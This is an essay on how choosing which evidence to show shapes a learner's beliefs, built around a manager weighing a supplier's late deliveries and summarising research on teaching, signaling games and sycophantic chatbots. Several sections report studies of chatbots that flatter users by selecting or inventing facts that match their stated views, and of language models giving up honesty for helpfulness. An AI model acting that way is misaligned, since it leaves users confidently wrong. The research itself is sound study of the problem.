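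Teaching theorists call this collusion. In the extreme case, teacher and learner agree on a code beforehand, and the digits of a single number could spell out the whole answer. The example is then no longer evidence in the usual sense. Goldman and Kearns ruled out such codes, but ordinary teaching includes milder forms of collusion, such as the café learner's inference from a cup of tea.

The manager and her adviser could cooperate in the same way. Suppose she trusts him to know the true rate, and knows that he always picks ten records whose share of late deliveries matches it as closely as possible. He shows her three late deliveries and seven on-time ones. A naive manager would move only to 0.55 and still drop the supplier. The aware manager concludes that the true rate lies between 0.25 and 0.35, so her mistaken prior can raise her estimate to no more than 0.32. She does better with ten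 representative records than the naive manager does with 14 chosen to offset her error.

This depends on both of them having the same method in mind. If she expects matching proportions and he shows her 14 on-time records to compensate for her prior, she will conclude that the supplier is almost never late.

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, measured how much a computer could gain from knowing that its examples were selected by a teacher. They asked people to teach simple rules about strings of characters, such as "the string must end in s" or "exactly five digits". The 39 teachers whose data they kept could give as many examples as they liked and label each as fitting the rule or not. Their examples tended to come in closely related groups. A teacher might give 12345 as a string that fits the five-digit rule, then 1234 as one that doesn't. Such a pair draws attention to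 the feature that matters, and random sampling would hardly ever produce it.

Ouyang and Frank then compared two simulated learners. The naive one considered only which rules fitted the labels. The aware one also considered which rule would have led a helpful teacher to give these examples. With some settings, the probability of the right answer was 0.25 for the naive learner and 0.8 for the aware one, and the aware learner was never noticeably worse. The test was easy, with only three candidate rules for each problem, and the two learners did equally well when the model's teacher had an α of 1. The aware learner gains most when it assumes that teachers choose examples carefully and they do. Ouyang and Frank also warn that wrong labels, which made up about 7 per cent of the labels in their study, might do more harm to a learner that assumes the teacher is helping.

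### What children infer from a lesson

An aware learner also draws conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) applies this to a toy that might have many hidden functions. If someone who doesn't know the toy stumbles on one function, a learner finds out nothing about the others. A knowledgeable and helpful teacher would demonstrate every function, because leaving one out would make the learner less likely to reach the right conclusion. So when such a teacher demonstrates only one function, the learner should conclude that there are no more.

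The researchers tested this with 85 children aged four and five at a science museum. The toy was made of coloured pipes and had four functions that were hard to spot. One tube squeaked when a child pulled it, another lit up, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes hid a mirror. An adult told 25 of the children she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak twice. The other 60 formed three comparison groups of 20. In one, the adult gave the same lesson but immediately broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In another, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. In the third, she only drew attention to the toy. She then encouraged all the children to play and find out how it worked.

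| What the adult did | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeaker | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Set it off by accident | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Only drew attention to the toy | 206 | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

On every measure, the children who received the full lesson differed significantly from the comparison groups taken together. They also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so the difference wasn't just a result of stopping sooner. The interrupted lesson provides the most informative comparison, because those children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration but had a reason to think that the adult might have shown them more.

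A second experiment divided 64 children into four groups. One group received the lesson directly, two watched the adult give it to another child or to a parent, and the fourth saw her make the toy squeak for her own enjoyment. Children taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions, compared with 0.75 for those who watched another child's lesson, 1.31 for those who watched a parent's lesson, and 1.00 for those who saw the adult amuse herself. Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because a teacher chooses examples to suit a particular learner's beliefs. A child can assume that another child knows about as much as they do, but can't assume this about a parent. The children may instead have paid less attention when the lesson was for a parent, though they learned about the squeaker equally well in both cases.

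Later work suggests that teaching reduces children's exploration only in some circumstances. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, preschoolers also played with a toy with four functions. Instruction reduced the variety of their actions only when the adult combined it with a demonstration of the target function. Teachers can also counteract the effect by explaining what they intend, according to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, a review of research on human teaching.

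An adviser who corrects a single error may mislead in the same way. If he talks only about deliveries, a manager who knows he chose what to tell her may conclude that nothing else about the supplier needs her attention, and not ask about a recent price rise. He can avoid this by telling her that he has looked only at deliveries.

### A chatbot that selects facts to please

The same selection rule can serve other aims. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a chatbot that picks whichever fact most increases the user's belief in what she has just said. Apart from the target, this is the posterior-effect criterion:

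$$\text{Teacher: } \arg\max_{d} P(h_{\text{true}} \mid d) \qquad\qquad \text{Chatbot: } \arg\max_{d} P(h_{\text{stated}} \mid d)$$

Chandra and colleagues asked whether chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to validate users' opinions, could explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. They report that a group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

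In the model, the user wonders which of two hypotheses is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts at 50–50. In each round she states one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it, so if she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true hypothesis and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one. The chatbot reports one of them, and the user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

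Each reply is sycophantic with probability π. Otherwise the chatbot picks one of the day's two facts at random and reports it truthfully. If the user says she is worried about the flu vaccine, and the two facts are a reassuring study and a child's severe allergic reaction, a sycophantic reply might mention the allergic reaction. In one version of the model, the chatbot may also lie and say that the study found a danger, while in the other it can only choose which true fact to report.

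Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false hypothesis at any point. A naive user, who assumes that every reply is impartial, multiplies or divides her odds on the false hypothesis by 1.5 after each fact, so she reaches 99 per cent certainty when misleading facts outnumber correct ones by 12. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by chance in a little under 1 per cent of conversations.

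An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and knows exactly how it selects facts when it is. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then uses the replies to learn both π and which hypothesis is true.

| | Chatbot may lie | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | False certainty becomes more common as π rises, reaching 50% when π is 1 | Less common than with lies, but still rises with π and is above the impartial rate even at 0.1 |
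| Informed user | Above the impartial rate when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, then declines from 0.6 | Above the impartial rate when π is 0.2 or more, and rises with π |

To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It led naive users to false certainty too, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above 0, because a user's early mistake didn't make the chatbot more likely to support it.

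Naive users can become convinced of a falsehood even when the chatbot reports only true facts, which favour the truth by three to two. The chatbot sees two facts each time and reports one. If the user states the false hypothesis, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent, whereas an impartial chatbot would give her a misleading fact only 40 per cent of the time. While she is undecided, she states each hypothesis equally often, so the effects of the chatbot's sycophancy cancel out. Once she leans toward the false hypothesis, she states it more often and gets more support for it. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, these probabilities imply that about 15 per cent of naive users will become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood.

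### Why informed users found true facts harder to resist

Informed users did better than naive ones, and on average they estimated fairly well how sycophantic the chatbot was. When it lied often, they noticed, stopped trusting it and stayed near 50–50, so false certainty became rarer at high values of π. A chatbot that selected true facts misled them more often than one that lied. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect statistically when the facts are true than when they are invented.

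In the model, an impartial chatbot agrees with an undecided user half the time. A sycophantic chatbot that is free to lie can agree every time, whereas an impartial one would agree ten times in a row in only about one in a thousand conversations. A sycophantic chatbot that has to tell the truth agrees 74 per cent of the time, because sometimes both facts go against the user. In 17 per cent of ten-round conversations, an impartial chatbot would also agree at least seven times, so a user needs many more rounds to tell it from a truthful sycophantic one.

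The learner also has good reason to keep listening to the chatbot. Agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everything and is willing to lie is not evidence, but if the chatbot can report only true facts, a supporting fact is still more likely when the hypothesis is true. Even if she knew that the chatbot was always sycophantic, she should multiply her odds by 1.3 after a fact that supports what she said, compared with 1.5 after a supporting fact from an impartial source. Because she rightly uses this evidence, a run of misleading facts can still lead her to the wrong conclusion.

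An ideal Bayesian will rarely be 99 per cent sure and wrong. If her assumptions about the chatbot are right, the rules of probability limit this to at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the values of π she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the increases they found were small, but quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people.

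Real people may be easier to mislead, even when they know precisely how the evidence arises. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. The participants knew how likely each kind of clue was if either suspect was guilty. Some clues pointed to one suspect, while others were irrelevant details of the investigation, equally likely whoever was guilty. People nevertheless revised their beliefs after 76 per cent of the irrelevant clues, and often returned to exactly 50 per cent, however strong the earlier evidence had been. They hardly ever did this when they instead saw a message saying that there was no new information. A communicator could therefore keep people from reaching a correct conclusion by adding true but irrelevant details.

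### From the chatbot to the adviser

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot is designed to agree with the user, whereas a teacher aims for true belief, so the spirals in their simulations are not evidence that teachers who select facts mislead people. The chatbot has no information about which hypothesis is true and isn't designed to convince the user of either. It supports whatever she has just said, which affects what she says next. If it were designed to lead her to the truth instead, it could report a correct fact 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an impartial chatbot. A naive user would learn faster and would almost never become sure of the falsehood.

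The findings about selection itself also apply to a teacher, because a naive learner updates the same way whatever the selector's motive. Even without making false statements, an adviser can move her beliefs a long way, toward the truth or away from it. Warning her that he selects his facts makes her safer but may not be enough. If he is sincere but mistaken about the supplier, checking his records won't expose the mistake, because they will all be genuine.

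The manager can tell a flatterer from a teacher by watching how the evidence changes with what she says. If she tells her adviser that the supplier is hardly ever late, a flatterer will bring her records of on-time deliveries, while a teacher compensating for her prior will bring her records of late ones. Neither set is a representative sample, and if she wants one she will need to ask for the whole file or a random draw from it.

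## Accurate beliefs, better decisions and whose probabilities count

The manager's beliefs about her supplier matter because she has to decide whether to keep it. Suppose keeping the supplier is worth 0.5 minus its true rate of late deliveries, and dropping it is worth 0. At the true rate of 0.3, keeping it is worth 0.2. But the manager expects a rate of 0.8, so she thinks keeping it would be worth −0.3 and plans to drop it.

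If she is a naive learner, seven on-time records, all 14 on-time records or the whole file would each change her mind. A teacher who wants her to believe the truth would choose the 14, but one who only wants her to decide well has no reason to prefer them to the other two sets.

### Speakers who inform and speakers who steer

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compares these aims in a game called signaling bandits. A listener chooses among several objects without knowing what they are worth. A speaker who knows can help by sending one message about the value of one feature, such as a colour.

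In the version that the researchers later used with people, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, red adds nothing and blue takes away 2. Spots add 1, a solid colour adds nothing and stripes take away 1. A red spotted mushroom is therefore worth 1, and a blue striped one is worth −3. Each tourist sees three of the nine kinds and picks one.

The model's tourist believes whatever the guide says and assumes that any feature the guide hasn't mentioned is worth 0 on average. The chance of picking a mushroom is proportional to *e* raised to three times its expected value, so the tourist usually picks the one that looks best but sometimes picks another. For example, the tourist might have to choose between a red spotted mushroom, a solid red one and a blue striped one.

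| What the guide says | True? | Chance of picking the best mushroom | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots are worth 1 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Spots are worth 2 | No | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Blue is worth −2 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Green is worth 2 | Yes | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The most useful statement is an exaggeration, because it makes the best mushroom stand out more, so the tourist is less likely to pick another by mistake. The statement about green is true but useless, since none of the three mushrooms is green. The exaggeration could do harm at the next patch, though. If the tourist has to choose there between a blue spotted mushroom, worth −1, and a solid red one, worth 0, the belief that spots are good will favor the blue one, and the stronger that belief is, the more likely the tourist is to choose wrongly.

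Sumers and colleagues defined three speakers. Each chooses a statement *u* with probability proportional to *e*^(β*U*), where *U* is what the speaker cares about and β is how strictly the speaker pursues it:

$$U_{\text{belief}} = \log P_L(w \mid u)$$

$$U_{\text{action}} = \log \pi_L(a^* \mid u, A)$$

$$U_{\text{combined}} = \sum_{a \in A} \pi_L(a \mid u, A)\, R(a, w)$$

Here *w* is the true set of feature values, and *P*_L is the listener's belief after hearing the statement. *A* is the set of objects on offer, *a*\* is the best of them, π_L is the probability that the listener picks a given object, and *R* is that object's true value.

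The belief speaker tries to make the listener believe the truth, like the teacher in the Bayesian model of pedagogy, with β in place of α. The action speaker decides which object the listener should take and tries to make that choice as likely as possible. The combined speaker leaves the choice to the listener and looks for the statement with the highest average reward, allowing for the listener's possible mistakes.

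In one set of three objects from the simulations, the action speaker got the listener to take the best object 74 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the combined speaker. But the combined speaker's listener earned slightly more, 0.48 against 0.46, because the combined speaker had also steered the listener away from a bad object.

The main simulation used coloured shapes instead of mushrooms and averaged the results over all 84 possible sets of three objects.

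| Speaker | Chance of a true statement | Chance that the listener picks the best object | Reward from the objects on offer | Reward across all sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.28 | 0.522 |

The belief speaker never says anything false, because a false statement would make the listener assign zero probability to the truth. But it ignores which objects the listener is facing. All true statements are equally informative to a listener with a uniform prior, so the speaker picks one at random, often about something that isn't there.

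The other two speakers earn their listeners more than twice as much reward in the choice at hand, but about two-thirds of their statements are false. When listeners apply the same belief to other sets of objects, their reward falls by more than half, to slightly below what the belief speaker's random truths would have earned (last column).

These differences appear only because every object has some value. Sumers and colleagues also simulated a game in which only one object has any value, and all three speakers behaved identically. Many laboratory studies of communication use tasks like that, with one correct object for the listener to identify, so we can't learn from them which aim a speaker has.

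### What changes when the speaker looks further ahead

The speakers in that simulation took into account only the three objects in front of the listener. When the researchers had them consider all nine at once, the combined speaker's statements were true 53 per cent of the time, up from 36, and the listener's reward across all sets of three rose from 0.522 to 0.949. The action speaker improved less, to 44 per cent true statements and a reward of 0.748. It still chose statements to direct the listener to a single best object, the green circle, so they were of little help in sets without one.

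A combined speaker that considers all nine objects and always picks the best statement is completely truthful. It always says that green is worth 2, and its listener earns 1.28. An action speaker that always picks its best statement is truthful only half the time, because the false statement "circles are worth 2" makes the green circle just as attractive. A combined speaker that always picks the best statement for only the three objects at hand also says something false about half the time.

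So this speaker tells the truth only because a true statement about an important feature is useful in many situations, while an exaggeration helps in few. If the range of choices were narrow enough, it would go back to exaggerating.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, made the speaker's foresight adjustable. If the listener will make *H* choices before hearing from the speaker again, the value of a statement is

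$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

where *U*_present is the expected reward from the current choice and *U*_future is the average over all the choices that might come up. With four choices to make, the current one gets a quarter of the weight.

This speaker could also give instructions, such as "take the red spotted mushroom". In simulations, instructions were best when the tourist had only one choice to make, and descriptions of features were better over longer periods. In one example with no green mushrooms on offer, a speaker with a short horizon told the tourist to take the red spotted one. A speaker with a somewhat longer horizon warned against blue, and one with a very long horizon talked about green, which didn't help with the present choice but mattered most for later ones.

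The supplier case works the same way. The manager may later have other decisions to make about the supplier, each with its own cut-off. Suppose that going ahead with some plan is worth *c* minus the true late rate, and that not going ahead is worth 0. If her estimate is *m* and the true rate is θ\*, she decides wrongly only when *c* falls between the two, and the mistake then costs her the distance from *c* to θ\*. If *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and her estimate is too high, her average loss is

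$$\int_{\theta^*}^{m} (c - \theta^*)\, dc = \tfrac{1}{2}(m - \theta^*)^2$$

The result is the same if her estimate is too low.

| Records shown | Her estimate | Gain in the present decision | Average loss across all cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 7 on time | 0.471 | 0.2 | 0.0146 |
| All 20 | 0.467 | 0.2 | 0.0139 |
| 14 on time | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.0006 |

The three sets of records are equally good for the principal's present decision. If she could later face any decision, the best set is the one that makes her estimate most accurate, because her average loss is half her squared error. An adviser should therefore aim for accuracy unless they know exactly what she has to decide, in which case they can choose records for that decision.

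### How people weigh truth against usefulness

These speakers are theoretical. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, used the signaling game to find out which aim real people have. In their first experiment, participants tried to be both truthful and useful. In the second, where the two aims conflicted, participants traded some of one for some of the other, without putting either first.

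The researchers described this with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{useful}} + (1 - \lambda)\, U_{\text{true}}$$

The usefulness term is the combined speaker's expected reward. The truth term is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a computer formalisation of the study, lists the weights that best fitted people's choices. Participants chose freely among 30 statements in the first experiment and judged whether to make a particular statement in the second.

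| Emphasis | λ when choosing a statement | λ when judging a given statement |
|---|---|---|
| On truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| On usefulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The exact value of λ depends on how the rewards are scaled, so a λ of 0.55 doesn't mean that people care slightly more about usefulness than truth. But even people whom the researchers had pushed toward one aim still cared somewhat about the other.

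In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), the false statement "Red is worth 1" can help a tourist by drawing them away from a bad blue mushroom, while the true statement "Spots are worth 1" does harm when the only spotted mushroom is blue. People indicated on a slider whether they would make such a statement or stay silent. With no special instructions, they became more willing to make a false statement the more helpful it was.

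Liu and colleagues gave language models the same task. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned before answering, it did not make false statements, however helpful, unless the researchers told it to care only about being helpful. With that instruction, it behaved much as people did by default. When the models could choose any statement, reasoning first made several of them more helpful and less honest. The models are long out of date, but the last result is a reason to check whether an AI adviser stays as honest when it reasons more about its user's decisions.

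People also adjust their advice to how long the listener will have to act without them. In the 2022 work, Sumers and colleagues had 99 people each advise 28 tourists, who would then visit zero, one or three more patches that the guide couldn't see. The guides preferred instructions when the tourist had no more patches to visit, and descriptions otherwise. They got no feedback on how the tourists did, so the change came from their own sense of what would help. They also regularly chose a true description over a helpful exaggeration, even though the model predicted exaggeration.

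A listener can infer from a statement which choices the speaker has in mind. Someone who says "take the red spotted one" is probably thinking only of the present choice, while someone who says "spots are worth 1" probably means it to apply to other choices too. A simulated listener who made this inference about the guides' statements earned an average of 0.94 on future choices, compared with 0.79 for one who took each statement literally. A manager could likewise ask whether her adviser chose his records to settle one decision or to give her a figure she can use again.

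A teacher can also consider what the learner would find out without help. Bridgers and colleagues asked children to choose which of two toys to teach someone else about, and varied how rewarding each toy was and how hard it was to work out what it did. According to Stanford News (2019), five- to seven-year-olds chose to teach things that were both rewarding and hard to learn alone. An earlier conference paper, *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, reports that children's choices fitted a model in which the teacher tries to give the learner the most reward for the least effort.

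By that standard, an adviser shouldn't spend much of the manager's time on a price rise she will see on her next invoice. The on-time records are a better use of her time if she would never look them up herself. The children's choices also suggest measuring a fact's value by comparing how the learner would do with and without it.

### Three measures of a fact's worth

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) make this comparison for explanations in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They define an explanation's goodness as the listener's expected reward after hearing it minus the listener's expected reward without it. Both expected rewards are calculated for the real situation, which the speaker knows and the listener doesn't. If the difference is negative, the speaker should have said nothing.

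In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it, asks why. He gives equal probability to four possibilities: such fires need thatch, drought, both, or either one. He therefore starts out 75 per cent sure that thatch plays a part. If thatch and drought were both necessary, "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" would both be true answers. Taken literally, only the first helps him decide about his roof, because it makes him certain that thatch plays a part, while the second lowers his confidence to 67 per cent.

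An adviser who has to correct a mistake needs to distinguish three measures. Let *P* be the principal's probabilities and *Q* the adviser's. The principal would take action *a*₀ with no new evidence and *a*_*d* after seeing the evidence *d*. The utility of an action *a* when the truth is θ is *U*(*a*, θ).

The principal's own value of information is what she would expect to gain from seeing evidence before she decides:

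$$V_1 = \sum_d P(d)\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\,U(a_d, \theta) - U(a_0, \theta) \mid d\,\big]$$

This is the standard measure in statistical decision theory. For each piece of evidence she might see, she works out how much it would improve her decision, and she weights that gain by how likely she thinks the evidence is.

The adviser can do the same sum for evidence that neither of them has seen yet, but with his own probabilities:

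$$V_2 = \sum_d Q(d)\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\,U(a_d, \theta) - U(a_0, \theta) \mid d\,\big]$$

If he already has the evidence and is deciding whether to show it to her, he doesn't need to average over what it might turn out to be:

$$V_3(d) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\,U(a_d, \theta) - U(a_0, \theta)\,\big]$$

In all three formulas, the principal's prior determines *a*₀ and *a*_*d*, because she will update and choose. The adviser has to predict her actions from her beliefs, including the mistaken ones, because using his own probabilities would assume that she already agrees with him and needs no correction. The formulas differ in whose probabilities they use to calculate how likely the evidence is and how good her actions would be.

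The first measure can never be negative. After any evidence, *a*_*d* is the best action given the principal's updated beliefs, so she can't expect it to turn out worse than *a*₀. The other two can be negative, since the adviser may foresee that a true fact will lead her to a worse decision.

### Seven deliveries, valued three ways

The manager is thinking of watching the supplier's next seven deliveries before she decides. If *k* of them are late, her estimate will be (8 + *k*)/17. One late delivery would leave it at 9/17, or 0.53, and she would still drop the supplier. She would keep the supplier only if all seven were on time, which would lower her estimate to 8/17, or 0.471.

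She thinks this very unlikely. With her Beta(8, 2) prior, the chance that the first delivery is on time is 2/10. Each on-time delivery raises the chance for the next, to 3/11 for the second and eventually 8/16 for the seventh. Multiplying the seven chances gives 1 in 1,430, or about 0.0007. Even then, she would expect to gain only 0.5 − 0.471, or 0.029, by keeping the supplier. The value of information to her is therefore 0.0007 × 0.029, or about 0.00002.

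The adviser knows that the true rate is 0.3. He puts the chance of seven on-time deliveries in a row at 0.7⁷, or 0.082, and her gain from keeping the supplier at 0.2. He therefore values watching the next seven deliveries at 0.082 × 0.2, or about 0.016.

He also has records of seven on-time deliveries in his file. If he shows them to her, she will update exactly as if she had watched seven on-time deliveries, and will keep the supplier. The contents of the records are certain, so showing them is worth the full 0.2.

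| | Chance that all seven are on time | Gain if she then keeps the supplier | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching seven deliveries, by her probabilities | 0.0007 | 0.029 | 0.00002 |
| Watching seven deliveries, by his probabilities | 0.082 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Showing seven on-time records, by his probabilities | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If one unit of utility is worth £10,000, the three figures come to about 21 pence, £165 and £2,000.

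The last figure applies to the seven records together and can't be divided among them. Six on-time records would bring her estimate to exactly 0.5, where keeping the supplier and dropping it are equally good options for her. One record alone wouldn't change her decision, so it has no value by this measure, although it would have some under the posterior-effect criterion because it moves her toward the truth. An adviser who valued facts one at a time by their effect on her decision might therefore never present the first one.

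The figure also depends on the manager being naive. The sceptical manager would still drop the supplier after seeing the same seven records, so showing them to her would be worth nothing.

### Why the manager undervalues the evidence she needs

Watching the seven deliveries is worth about 800 times as much by the adviser's probabilities as by the manager's. She thinks the run of on-time deliveries is about 118 times less likely than he does, and she expects about a seventh of the gain he expects if it happens. Both differences come from her mistaken belief, which the evidence would correct, so she sees less reason to test the belief the more firmly she holds it.

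She would also see little value in more evidence. Watching 14 deliveries is worth 0.00014 by her probabilities and 0.071 by the adviser's. Learning the exact late rate would be worth only 0.0012 to her, or £12, because she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the rate is below one half, in which case keeping the supplier would gain her 0.06 on average. By the adviser's probabilities, the same information is worth 0.2, or £2,000. When she turns it down, she is reasoning correctly from a mistaken prior, not being stubborn or careless.

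She doesn't underrate how strong the evidence would be if she saw it. The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. By her own probabilities, seven on-time deliveries are about 75 times more likely if the late rate is below one half than if it is above. Seeing them would raise her belief that the rate is below one half from 2 to 60 per cent.

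Warstadt, Agha and Franke (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, found that the Bayes factor is also the best predictor of how relevant people judge an answer to be, outperforming measures based on the change in people's uncertainty. They asked people yes-or-no questions, such as whether a wedding would be outdoors, and measured how far various answers changed their beliefs. In the manager's case, a measure of added certainty would give the seven records a negative score, because they take her from 98 per cent sure of one answer to 60 per cent sure of the other.

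So the manager would probably agree that the records were relevant once she had seen them, but she has no reason to look for them. If her adviser offers to answer any question, she will ask about what seems uncertain to her. Suppose she is considering two replacement suppliers and knows that one is better by 0.05, but not which one. Finding out is worth 0.025 to her, over a thousand times more than watching her present supplier's deliveries. An adviser who ranked facts by how much the manager expects to gain from learning them would tell her which replacement was better, and she would drop a supplier she should have kept.

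The opposite can happen after her estimate has been corrected. With the seven on-time records, her estimate is 0.471 and she plans to keep the supplier. She would value watching two more deliveries before deciding at 0.006, because if both were late, she would expect the supplier to be late more than half the time and would drop it. The adviser knows that dropping it would be a mistake. By his probabilities, there is a 9 per cent chance that both deliveries will be late and that she will lose 0.2 by dropping the supplier, so watching them is worth −0.018. A naive Bayesian is always willing to look at free evidence, but someone who knows more can sometimes predict that it will hurt her.

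The adviser can use his measures without being certain of the true rate. If he began with no opinion, a Beta(1, 1) prior, and knows only what is in the file, his own estimate is 0.32. By his probabilities, showing the manager seven on-time records is worth 0.18, a little less than before. Watching the next seven deliveries is worth 0.025, a little more than before, partly because a run of on-time deliveries would lower his estimate as well as hers.

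But if the true rate were 0.8 and he believed it was 0.3, he would still value showing her the seven records at 0.2, even though seeing them would leave her 0.3 worse off.

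## Experiments comparing targeted with neutral evidence

In theory, records chosen to suit the manager's prior correct her mistake with far fewer deliveries than a random sample. To test this on people, an experimenter would give two groups with mistaken beliefs the same number of true facts, in the same format and from the same source, but would choose the facts based on the recipient's beliefs in only one group. Few experiments come close to that design, but several test parts of it.

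### Examples drawn from the learner's own guess

Evidence can depend on what a learner believes and still teach her nothing. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who tells a chatbot her current hypothesis, *h*\*, and gets back an example typical of that hypothesis instead of one typical of the world. She is a naive learner, and she states each hypothesis with a probability equal to her belief in it. Averaged over everything she might say and every example she might get, her posterior for a hypothesis *h* is

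$$\sum_d \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}\;\sum_{h^*} P(d \mid h^*)\,P(h^*) \;=\; P(h)\sum_d P(d \mid h) \;=\; P(h)$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule, and the sum after it is the chance that she gets the example *d*. The sum equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel and leave her prior. Her belief after seeing an example therefore equals her prior on average.

Suppose the manager again thinks the late rate is either 80 per cent or the true 30 per cent, and gives the true rate a probability of 0.1. A chatbot that makes up a delivery to match whichever rate she mentions will describe a late one 75 per cent of the time. A late delivery lowers her belief in the true rate to 0.04 and an on-time one raises it to 0.28, so on average her belief stays at 0.1. A real delivery picked at random would raise it to 0.21 on average, and an adviser who chose an on-time record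 would raise it to 0.28.

Each user, however, keeps getting examples that fit what she said, so she becomes more certain of it. If a thousand managers with this prior talked to the chatbot for long enough, about 900 would become almost certain of the wrong rate and about 100 almost certain of the right one, even though none would have received any information about the supplier.

Batista and Griffiths conclude more broadly that information shaped by a user's hypotheses makes her more confident without bringing her any closer to the truth. Their proof supports this only when the examples depend on her hypothesis and on nothing else. The adviser also takes her belief into account, but he combines it with what he knows about the supplier. (The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations is an intermediate case, since it chose among real facts to please the user.)

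### Random sequences and counterexamples

Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment with 557 people, based on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, and the first example was 2-4-6. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is "even numbers that go up by two". After each sequence, participants stated their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They saw three sequences, and the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supplied the last two.

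The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for five groups.

| What the chatbot did | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed even numbers that broke the person's stated guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person's thinking, and chose sequences freely | 11.8% | – |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the stated guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
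| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had almost the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Both made people slightly more confident, though more than nine in ten of them were wrong. Counterexamples clearly reduced confidence compared with confirming examples. More people found the rule with counterexamples (14.1 per cent) than with confirming examples (8.4 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance.

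Surprisingly, people shown random sequences did about twice as well as people shown counterexamples, even though the chatbot chose the counterexamples in response to each person's guess. Batista and Griffiths did not report a direct test between these two groups, but with roughly 100 people in each, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred.

The probable explanation is that the counterexamples ruled out too few of people's wrong beliefs. The researchers' example, 2-8-14, contradicts "goes up by two", but someone who sees it can switch to "goes up in equal steps" or "goes up", which are also wrong. Random sets of even numbers contradict many such rules at once. If the numbers come in random order, five sequences in six will not be ascending, so almost everyone who saw two sequences would have had to abandon "goes up". People in the other group saw a descending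 sequence only if the chatbot happened to choose one.

An invented example shows how much better a counterexample could have been. Suppose someone who has seen 2-4-6 is considering four rules and cares only about which of them each new sequence rules out.

| Rule | Belief after 2-4-6 | After 2-8-14 | After 14-2-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers going up by two | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Even numbers going up in equal steps | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
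| Even numbers going up | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Any even numbers (the true rule) | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1 |

Both new sequences contradict the person's favourite guess, and they contain the same numbers. A teacher following the posterior-effect criterion would choose 14-2-8, because it most increases the person's belief in the true rule. The chatbot was told only to contradict the stated guess, so the experiment doesn't test the criterion. It shows that evidence aimed at the one belief a person mentions can do worse than evidence chosen without regard to their beliefs. The manager's adviser could make the same mistake by disproving her stated reason for distrusting the supplier while leaving her with three others.

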